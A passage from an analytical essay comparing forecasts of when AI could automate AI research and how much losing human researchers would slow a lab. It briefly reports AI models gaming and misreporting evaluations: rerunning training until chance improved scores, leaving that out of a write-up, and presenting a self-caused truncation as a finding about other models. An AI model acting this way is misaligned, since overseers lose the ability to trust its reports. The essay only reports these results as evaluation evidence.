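AI's research taste in those settings is still only that of a median researcher at that point. Losing all human staff would slow software research by about 23%, mostly because the lab would lose their taste. A slowdown of that size just passes Cotra's 25% test for full automation.

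At SAR, the AI's research taste equals the top human researcher's, so in the model it replaces everyone, and the lab's taste is 3.7 with or without people. If AI's coding has improved as above, losing the staff has almost no effect on research pace. This is what the AI Futures Project means when it describes SAR as making all human researchers obsolete.

The result depends on treating taste as a single number on which people and AI can be ranked. In the model, the second-best judge of experiments adds nothing once the best one can make unlimited copies of itself. But a person with worse taste overall might still notice things that the AI misses. The model leaves this out, and even a small effect would change the answer. If people and AI together had just over 11% better taste than AI alone, losing all the people would cut research effort by more than 10%. There is no good estimate of how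 much people would add, but 11% seems plausible for the best researchers in the field.

The model also assumes that research needs only coding, taste and compute. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, worries about what he calls "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI reasons soundly and does what the lab wants. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and no amount of technical skill can make up for them, they could delay even the Automated Coder. People who can tell when an AI's result is wrong would then stay valuable for longer than the model implies. In his own forecast, Halstead also gives a 25% chance that unknown research steps that nobody can rush will stretch the takeoff after the Automated Coder to at least six months. Such steps would slow a lab with or without its staff, and would make people more valuable only if people were better than AI at getting through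 them.

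## Forecasts that put the automation of AI research in the early 2030s

In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually learns every research task, after which the lab can do without its staff. Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model in February 2026 in which AI never learns the last few tasks. In his median case, AI can do 99% of AI research by 2032, but losing nine in ten researchers would still slow software research by 20% to 55%, both before and after that date.

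Two models of the whole economy and a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, give similar years. They differ from Kwa's model on what happens to the staff, largely because they treat the last few tasks differently.

### Kwa's model

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. One of his complaints about the larger model was that a single parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster and faster, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

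His model consists of two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^β × *S*^(1 − *d*)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*₅₀))

In the first equation, *S* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and β set how much labour and compute matter, and *d* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation makes *f* follow an S-shaped curve, σ, as effective compute grows. *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets the curve's steepness.

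Most of the assumptions about people are in the term *L* / (1 − *f*). As in the AI Futures Model, researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, so at 90% automation each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. Unlike in that model, extra work on one task can't make up even slightly for a shortage on another, and AI is always fast enough at its tasks that nobody has to wait for it. Research labour therefore depends entirely on how quickly people finish their tasks, and they always have some because the S-shaped curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

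Kwa calls two of these assumptions, the lack of substitution and the lack of full automation, deliberately conservative, meaning that they weaken the case for fast progress. Another assumption strengthens that case by letting labour and compute combine without any ceiling, so a lab with a fixed staff can progress at any speed if it has enough compute.

The parameter values are educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Under these assumptions, AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. A lab's staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

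METR's research note gives two medians for 99% automation, late 2032 in its introduction and mid-2032 further down. The difference hardly matters, because Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, though he is more confident about the general period. If ideas get harder to find at close to the fastest rate in his range, the median moves only to 2034, and he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That confidence depends on automation continuing to follow the same curve all the way up, and in early 2026 there was very little data on even the lower half of the curve.

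### Why automation doesn't reduce the loss

Suppose nine in ten researchers leave. The AI systems and compute stay, so *f*, *C* and *S* are the same immediately before and after, and the new pace as a share of the old one is

(0.1*L* / (1 − *f*))^α ÷ (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α = 0.1^α.

The automated share cancels. Kwa doesn't draw this conclusion himself, but it follows directly from his first equation. His ranges put α between about 0.10 and 0.35, so software research slows by between 20% and 55%. With α at 0.21, near the middle, the loss is 38%:

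| Share of tasks AI can do | Pace with full staff | Pace with a tenth of the staff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 50% | 1.16 | 0.71 | 38% |
| 90% | 1.62 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 99% | 2.63 | 1.62 | 38% |

The paces are relative to a fully staffed lab without AI, with compute and software held fixed. A lab that can automate 99% of its research and has kept a tenth of its staff moves exactly as fast as one that can automate 90% and has kept everyone. More automation can therefore make up for lost staff, but a lab would always move faster if it kept them.

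The loss would fall below 10% only if α were less than about 0.046, under half the lowest value in the range. Bigger training runs would continue after a walkout and reduce the effect on overall progress. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute, so the overall loss would be about 12% to 35%, which is still too much for the staff to count as marginal.

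If everybody left, research would stop completely, even at 99.9999% automation. Kwa's lab never reaches even adequacy, the easiest of Cotra's three milestones.

The effects cancel because AI in this model multiplies human labour and adds none of its own. At 99% automation, people do only a hundredth of the tasks, but each person's work counts for a hundred times as much.

This makes the result fragile if AI can do the leftover tasks after all, even slowly and expensively. With α at 0.21, nine in ten researchers would become marginal once AI could do about 1.3 times as much of the leftover work as the full staff does. Across Kwa's range for α, this multiple runs from about 0.35 to 2.5. AI could be less efficient than people at these tasks, as long as the lab could afford to run enough of it.

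The result also needs a huge supply of AI labour on the tasks AI has already taken over. At 99% automation, the full staff puts a hundred times as much labour into each remaining task as it did before AI. Human labour therefore limits the pace of research only if AI supplies more than a hundred times the pre-AI amount of labour on each automated task. If AI supplied only ten times the pre-AI amount, AI labour would be the limit, and a tenth of the staff could keep up with it.

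The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that automation never quite finishes, so its curve levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. Kwa finds that exact level somewhat arbitrary. His criticism is fair, but his own limit of 100% isn't based on evidence either. He chose it to keep the forecast cautious, not because he had identified research tasks that AI will never do. His model is useful for predicting what happens if some essential task stays out of AI's reach, but not for judging whether one will.

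### The Full Takeoff Model

An older model does let AI reach 100% automation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it.

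Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considered anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Among other things, he looked at how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2 and, in his word, "heroically" extrapolated from the link between human brain size and IQ.

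His Full Takeoff Model simulates how the world crosses this gap. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. AI then speeds up work on chips and software and makes the economy grow faster, which pays for a larger training run at the next step. With best-guess settings, crossing the gap takes about 5 years, compared with about 12 without AI's help. The median across simulations with varied settings is about 3 years. For tasks in chip and software research alone, the median is 4.3 years, mainly because AI is likely to reach the 20% mark earlier there.

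The original dates vary with how the model is run. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's chosen settings gave 2040 for AI that can do all cognitive work. His own report gives a median of 2043, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These dates are for the whole economy, but Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work, so an AI lab should be able to automate its research a little sooner.

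Once AI has automated 100% of tasks in this model, a lab's human researchers would soon be marginal to its research pace. A task is automated only when AI is good enough to do it and there is enough compute to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing it. This definition compares AI with people and doesn't measure what people add to AI, but in practice there would soon be far more AI labour than human labour. Davidson expected AI of this kind to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. If people supplied a tenth of all labour and there were no tasks only they could do, losing nine in ten of them would reduce total labour by 9%. Research would slow by less than that, since it also depends on compute.

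At 99% automation the answer could be very different, depending on how much labour AI supplies. Davidson's formula for combining tasks has the same form as the AI Futures Model's formula for coding labour, but its ρ is −0.5, so extra work on one task more easily makes up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do 99% of research tasks and all the researchers work on the remaining 1%. If AI supplies ten times as much labour on each of its tasks as people used to, losing nine in ten researchers reduces the lab's total labour by about 1%. The loss is about 12% if AI supplies a thousand times as much, 57% at a hundred thousand times, and 90% with unlimited AI labour.

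So adding AI labour makes the lab more dependent on its remaining people, until AI can do the last task and the dependence disappears. The change probably wouldn't be so sudden in a real lab, because AI would get better at the last tasks gradually. But the growing dependence means that a forecast for 99% automation, such as Kwa's, can't be used as a forecast for 100%.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do more of the world's work, and the extra income pays for more compute. An imaginary planner sets investment to make the average household as well off as possible over time. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with median settings predicts that AI that can do everything will arrive in 2034.

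The model behind that date gives strange results for the years before it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a quarter of the world's output. They also considered its default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how automation might unfold, not as precise predictions.

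GATE can't answer the staff-loss question for a lab, because it has no researchers to remove. Software efficiency grows at the rate

*g* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ,

slowing further as it nears a fixed limit. Here *I* is the money spent on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. A dollar has the same effect whether it pays for a person, an AI or a chip.

Epoch AI's model includes people only in the wider economy. It adds human and AI workers together on any task that AI can do. At 100% automation, that means every task, and a person is one more worker among a very large number. Epoch AI assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour perfectly in all work, although it admits that much of this work would need robots or other equipment.

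Potlogea and Ho explain that full automation in GATE means only that AI can do every task, not that there is enough AI to do all the work. By the default figures in Epoch AI's documentation, all the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 would have supported about 10,000 AI workers on the hardest task. That would be a large research staff for one lab but a negligible addition to the world's workforce, so a lab could replace its researchers well before the economy could replace everyone else.

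Greenblatt reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and thought it made fatal assumptions about the most important questions. In his view, it effectively leaves out the possibility that AI will do research faster or better than people. He also objected that it doesn't separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used for training and running AI. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE doesn't allow for AI improving itself rapidly while the rest of the economy carries on much as before, which limits its use for questions about a single lab's staff.

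### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt's own forecast defines full automation of AI research in almost the same terms as the staff-loss question. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, he defines it as the point where firing all the humans would slow things down by only about 5%. This is stricter than the working threshold for marginal researchers, so a lab that passed his test would also meet that threshold, assuming that keeping a tenth of the staff would be no worse than keeping none.

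At that time he gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and 30% for parity, an easier milestone that he takes from Cotra. His median for parity was early 2031, while Cotra's was early 2030.

By August his expectations seem to have moved earlier. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave his median as 2031. If he meant the same thing by "full automation" as in the spring, he now gave the harder milestone roughly the date he had earlier given the easier one. He had been even more cautious in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where he gave a 25% chance that AI would be capable of largely automating AI research within four years, and a 50% chance within eight. When that interview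 was recorded, AI could do software tasks that took people about an hour and a half.

His main reason for expecting automation this soon is that labs can train AI directly on AI research. In a training exercise, the AI might get eight chips and have to train the best small language model it can, with the result scored automatically. Progress is also easier to see than in mathematics, where there is often no way to tell how close a failed proof came. If the goal is to train a model twice as fast, the AI can tell when it is halfway there. Labs can also keep adding improvements in machine learning, because one usually doesn't undo another.

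Patel doubted that such exercises would teach an AI to come up with something like scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to its size, data and compute. Greenblatt answered that the big ideas in machine learning are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that getting many small details right has often been the harder part. He thought AI could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but said that such researchers aren't much help to the labs.

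Greenblatt's median expectation is that once AI research is fully automated, a single year will bring four or five years' worth of AI progress. Compute can't grow nearly that fast, so better algorithms would have to supply most of it. He estimates that five years of progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvements, though his own example suggests it could take closer to ten. He thinks a lab could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years earlier, with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If so, six years of better algorithms were worth about three years of overall progress.

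Patel's other objection was that AI has improved so much because thousands of human experts have produced examples and exercises for it to learn from. Greenblatt pointed out that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending can be essential, as can a small share of research tasks. Greenblatt's better argument was that labs have mainly got better at knowing which exercises to build, and increasingly use AI to build them. Patel's objection is also mostly about people outside the research staff. If he is right, a lab might manage without its researchers but still need many other people.

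Greenblatt expects decisions about the largest experiments to be the hardest part to automate, because a lab gets only a few tries at them and can't easily turn them into exercises. In the spring, he tested AI systems on several projects. On two very large software projects, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, held back by poor ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue. He thought their judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to work independently, and that they were at least several years from matching the top experts at getting results from expensive experiments.

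He also expected the AI to do much better if a person gave it 15 minutes of advice every day or so, because its mistakes were often obvious to someone who hardly knew the project. The AI wasn't very good at using the advice. At 15 minutes a day, though, a tenth of a lab's staff could advise a large number of projects. Most of the researchers could then become marginal some time before Greenblatt's date for full automation, which requires a lab to do almost as well with no people to advise the AI.

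## The case that people will stay necessary for longer

If 15 minutes of advice a day can keep an AI on course, a lab could do without most of its people long before AI can do everything. Sceptics think research needs much more from people than that. Some of their arguments imply only that automation will come later. Others imply that a lab would still depend on its people after automating most of its work, and these bear directly on how much losing staff would slow research.

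### Research with many goals at once

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, makes his fullest case in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects. He thinks AI is already automating engineering and will take over basic model research too, including choices about a model's architecture. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because AI systems get more complicated as they improve, which makes the next improvement harder. He calls this the "complexity brake", a term he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

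Lambert expects people to stay necessary for longer mainly because AI does best when it has a single number to improve, such as a small model's prediction error. A lab's product has to be good at many things, and improving one can damage another. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, is in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls great excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

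Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 reply to AI 2027, recalls that a small set of synthetic instruction-following data unexpectedly made Tülu 3 better at mathematics and reasoning. It describes this as a lucky find that a lab could not reach by steady optimisation. That may be true, but an AI that runs far more experiments than people can will also make more lucky finds, provided it notices them.

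Greenblatt replied under the post that AI 2027 already allowed for most of this. In its forecast, automated coding speeds up research only fivefold, and Greenblatt himself expected about threefold. The bigger speedups come once AI is better than people at the whole job, including messy data work. He and Lambert mainly disagreed about how long people without AI help would need to get from a superhuman AI coder to that point. Greenblatt guessed 3 to 10 years rather than 30, partly because the field went from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to GPT-4 in about ten years, though he admitted that growing compute drove much of that progress. Lambert didn't think such a short estimate applied to AI research and called AI 2027's figure poorly grounded. Greenblatt agreed that it was, but saw no better way to forecast than to guess. They were arguing about the date, not about what a lab would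 lose if its staff left afterwards.

Lambert's argument about managing agents is more relevant to losing staff. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents, and a few people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. So he expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

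Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August, while researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Spending doesn't measure output, but the gap suggests that few people have learned to direct large numbers of agents.

If Lambert is right about the bottleneck, a lab would suffer badly if it lost its best few researchers, however much it had automated, but losing the others might hardly affect it. His argument therefore counts strongly against replacing everybody, but much less against the claim that nine in ten researchers could become marginal.

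### Rare experts and failed training runs

In 2025 Lambert quoted Dwarkesh Patel's question about why AI, having memorised so much human knowledge, hadn't made a single discovery. By the time Patel debated Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he was citing AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. His doubts were now about new concepts. AI had found counterexamples to conjectures, he said, but had come up with nothing like the idea of topology.

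Greenblatt thought AI was already producing small pieces of new theory and would progress to larger ones. Patel suggested that by 2030 researchers would have used up the easy ideas in machine learning, leaving problems as deep as those at the frontier of mathematics. Greenblatt agreed this was possible, but expected most of the work to still depend on complicated infrastructure and good intuition about experiments. Deeper problems would delay full automation, but they would keep people necessary beyond that delay only if people stayed better than AI at solving them.

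Patel also asked why the many people trying to make AI reason in 2022 didn't succeed sooner if intelligence is what research needs. The breakthrough seemed to require much more compute. Greenblatt answered that those researchers would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment immediately and without bugs, and that plentiful compute makes up for imperfect settings. Patel's point counts against a rapid takeoff, but it doesn't make staff look more important. If compute was limiting progress, losing some researchers would have slowed it less.

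His best argument for the value of particular people was about big training runs that go wrong. He said that, according to rumours, the cause is often a subtle bug, and working out which experiment would reveal it seems to depend on the taste of "extremely few humans". Greenblatt had heard a supporting rumour that Google DeepMind had an unusually good training run soon after the researcher Noam Shazeer joined, supposedly because Shazeer had read through the code and known where to look for bugs.

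Even so, Greenblatt expects that finding bugs will be one of the easier skills to teach an AI. A lab can plant a bug in a training recipe and check whether the AI finds it, and this often doesn't take much compute.

Until AI can do this work, the effect of a walkout depends on who stays. Suppose three people at a lab can diagnose a failed run, and nine in ten staff leave at random. The chance that at least one of the three stays is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the lab could choose whom to keep, it would need to keep only those three for this job.

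Patel's other main reason for doubt was that AI relies on data from human experts. After the debate, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that several years of progress could happen in one year.

### Three ways an explosion could fail

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. The report describes three ways automation might fail to lead to explosive progress, with very different consequences for staff.

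In a "fizzle", AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive the next round of improvement, and capabilities level off. This would weaken forecasts of superintelligence, but it would not protect researchers' jobs, because a lab could progress slowly even with its research fully automated and its staff marginal.

In the Amdahl's law version of the argument, AI automates coding and experiments but not, for example, the invention of whole new research programmes. A project might need 50 days of coding, 40 days of running experiments and 10 days of human decisions. If AI makes coding almost instant, the project takes 50 days instead of 100. If nine in ten staff then left, and everyone had shared the decisions evenly, the decisions would take 100 days, the project would take 140, and the lab's pace would fall by 64%. If one research leader had made all the decisions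 and stayed, the pace wouldn't fall at all. Amdahl's law gives the same twofold speedup from automating coding in both cases, so it can't show how many people the lab needs.

The "expanding pie" is the strongest case that losing staff would have a large effect. In this scenario, whenever AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. People would therefore remain central even if AI were extremely capable and progress were very fast. Kwa's model gets a similar result by assuming that AI can never do a few tasks, but in the expanding pie, people still have work even if AI learns every task on today's list.

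People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that faster research would soon overcome each new bottleneck. The new work might also need only a few people. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of hard-to-automate tasks, which would be some evidence for the expanding pie.

Evidence probably won't settle in advance when human staff will become marginal. When AI automates another set of tasks, optimists can take it as a sign that more will follow, while sceptics can answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Hiring is a poor guide too, because a lab could sideline its researchers before it changed whom it hires and fires.

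### How widely researchers share these doubts

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Sixteen were sceptical of explosive growth for technical reasons, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

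Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. A PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle with this.

Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Lab researchers said they held their view because they had seen progress first-hand. But strong believers are also more likely to join a lab, and sceptics noted that labs need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank.

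The sample can't show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues didn't choose the 182 people they invited at random. They found some through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal connections. The interviews took place before the advances of 2026. The researchers also defined automation loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, so a participant could expect it soon and still think people would remain indispensable.

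A few interview answers relate to what would happen if a lab's staff left, though the interviews didn't cover that question directly. One lab researcher expected human time to stop limiting progress once AI could judge its own answers well enough. A professor said that when people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

### AI on real research work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can judge its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

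On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The last result is the most worrying for a lab that wants to run without staff, because an AI that can't recognise better work can't be relied on to check its own.

A score of 82% means that a piece of work met 82% of its requirements, and models may be meeting the easy ones, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round in October. The score therefore doesn't show that AI is 82% of the way to replacing anyone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch AI had to drop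 a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

This is good evidence that AI still needed people in late 2026, at least for work like Epoch AI's. But Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, and its tasks include graphic design. The test also has AI working alone, whereas after a walkout a tenth of the researchers would remain to correct its work. If their checking set the pace, losing nine in ten checkers would cut output by 90%, however quick each check was. If experiments set the pace and the remaining staff could check all the results, the loss might be small. The scores don't include how long corrections take, so they don't show which case applies.

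Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to a lab's own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

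Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Sol's write-up left this out and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't fully match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea, not just having one, can be hard for AI.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and many attempts by human researchers fail. It also covers only one problem. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, so the result is better evidence about 2026 than about the early 2030s, when full automation arrives in several of the forecasts.

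### Need or choice

In a September 2026 account of its research, OpenAI wrote that choosing priorities and picking out promising ideas and results remain jobs for people, as do decisions about scaling up, pausing or deploying a system. This could mean that the research would suffer without them, or that OpenAI wants people in charge whether or not they speed it up.

Some of the figures Kahn reports from the same account suggest that agents still need people. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents, but this is harder to interpret. Researchers may keep planning for themselves because AI does it badly, or because it is the part of the job they least want to give up.

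The company's plans point more to people staying involved by choice than by necessity. By March 2028 it wants an AI researcher that can set its own research questions, which is part of the role it now gives to people. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the core challenge is keeping people involved as AI research is automated, not the automation itself. This suggests he thinks research could continue without them.

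Lambert also expects company leaders to keep control of money and compute rather than let AI spend billions of dollars' worth of compute as it likes. Greenblatt replied that if AIs doing research were making very fast progress, their efficiency gains would save far more compute than they used, so companies would have good reason to let them use it. Lambert himself doesn't expect human control of compute to slow progress substantially. Even if people do keep that control, a few executives can divide up a budget without a large research staff.

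Losing staff can slow a lab's research because the lab chose to require human approval. If a researcher must approve every large experiment and most of the lab's researchers leave, experiments will pile up waiting for approval, even if the AI would have made the same decisions. The lab could end that slowdown by dropping the rule, but dropping a rule wouldn't end a slowdown caused by a skill its AI lacks.

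Competition may push labs to drop such rules. Toner and colleagues expect it to drive labs to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Without slowdowns or standards like these, a lab that waits for its staff could fall behind one that doesn't.

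## Which research tasks still need people, and which people

If a lab drops its rules about human approval, it needs staff only for work that AI can't take over. The forecasts disagree about how much of that work there will be. In Kwa's model AI never learns the last few tasks, while in the AI Futures Model it eventually learns them all. Measuring how much AI adds to a lab's research labour can't resolve this disagreement, because two labs with the same labour uplift can slow down by very different amounts if their staff walk out.

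### The same uplift with opposite results

Suppose a lab has a parallel uplift of 10 and then loses nine in ten of its researchers. Let the labour exponent α be 0.3, roughly half of Redwood's 0.55, as the square-root rule suggests for a change in headcount.

If AI labour can replace human labour on any task, people supply 1 unit of the lab's labour and AI supplies 9. After the walkout the lab has 9.1 units, or 91% of what it had, and its research pace is

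0.91^0.3 ≈ 0.97

times the old pace. The lab has slowed by about 3%, so the people who left were marginal.

Now suppose instead that people do tasks AI can't do at all, and that the rest of the research has to wait for them. AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, so the staff can all work on the last tenth and get through ten times as much of it. The uplift is still 10. But the walkout now cuts effective labour to a tenth, and the pace falls to

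0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.50

of its old level. The lab has lost half its speed.

With α at 0.3, research pace stays within 10% of its old level as long as labour stays above about 70%. If AI can replace people anywhere and the uplift is *U*, the walkout removes 0.9 of the lab's *U* units of labour. The staff are then marginal if

1 − 0.9/*U* > 0.70,

which holds for any uplift above about 3. If AI can't replace people at all, no uplift is large enough, because the uplift cancels out, as it does in Kwa's model.

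### How much of people's work AI could take over

Most labs are probably somewhere in between. AI might do a task worse than the staff, or more slowly, and still be much better than nobody. Let *a* be the share of people's remaining work that AI could supply if they left. The tenth who stay supply 0.1 of that work themselves, so the lab's labour falls to

0.1 + *a*

of its old level, where *a* can be at most 0.9.

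| *a* | Labour after the walkout | Fall in research pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.81 | 91% | 3% |

The bottom row shows the lab where AI can replace people on any task. AI spreads its labour over all tasks, so the work people used to do gets 91% as much labour as before, 10% from the remaining staff and 81% from AI.

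An AI that could do only a tenth of people's remaining work would reduce the loss from 50% to 38%, but it would have to do about 60% of that work for the staff to be marginal.

The formula assumes that AI can supply the same share of every task people still do. Suppose it could instead take over half of those tasks completely and do nothing on the other half. The remaining staff would all move to the tasks AI can't do, but those tasks would still get only 20% of their old labour, and the lab would slow by 38% instead of 14%. The staff would be marginal in such a lab only if AI could take over about 86% of the tasks people still do. Using an average value of *a* can therefore understate how much a lab would slow if it lost staff.

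### Why the share of code written by AI doesn't reveal it

None of the main forecasts gives a value for *a*, and the figures that labs publish about their use of AI can't supply one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But *a* describes the work that AI hasn't taken over, which this figure doesn't cover. In both versions of the example lab, AI does nine-tenths of the work, yet the loss from the walkout is 3% in one and 50% in the other.

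AI-written code may also depend on an engineer who decided what to build and noticed when the first attempt was wrong. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. If the people who choose the goals left, Claude could still write most of the code, but that code might be less useful.

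Asking staff how much AI helps them has the same problem. METR's note on Kwa's model suggests using employees' estimates of their uplift to estimate the share of research AI can automate, since a tenfold uplift and 90% automation are equivalent in the model. That may be reasonable for estimating the share, but it doesn't show how AI would handle the other 10% if it had to.

To measure *a*, a lab would have to remove people from some of its projects. It could choose the projects at random, remove nine in ten of their researchers for a few months, and compare the results with those of fully staffed projects. The test would be expensive, and at first it would somewhat understate how well AI could replace people, because the lab would have had no reason to train it for the work they were doing. It would also miss any work the removed researchers had done for the lab as a whole.

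OpenAI describes something like a natural experiment for one kind of work, helping researchers whose experiments aren't running properly. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Coding agents seem to have taken over most of this work, so *a* is probably high for it. But researchers can tell within minutes whether a fix has worked, whereas they may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

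### What happens if the best researchers leave, or only they stay

In the calculations so far, everyone who leaves is equally useful. The AI Futures Model has a way to relax this, because it gives researchers different amounts of research taste. It assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The model's top researcher, with a taste of 3.7 against the median of 1, is the best in a thousand, or at the 99.9th percentile. That point is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation of the logarithm is

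σ = ln 3.7 / 3.09 ≈ 0.42,

and average taste is e^(σ²/2) ≈ 1.09. The evidence for this shape is a survey with 12 answers, which suggested that taste rises at about the same rate near the top of the distribution as it does from the median upwards. The AI Futures Project itself advises taking the survey with a huge grain of salt.

| Who remains | Average taste | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.09 | – |
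| A random tenth | about 1.09 | about 0% |
| Everyone except the best tenth | 0.98 | −11% |
| Only the best tenth | 2.14 | +95% |

Taste multiplies research output in the model, so the last row implies, strangely, that a lab that would otherwise lose half its speed because AI can't replace anyone would lose only 2% if it kept the best tenth of its staff (0.50 × 1.95 ≈ 0.98). It also implies that a lab where AI can replace people anywhere would almost double its speed by keeping only that tenth.

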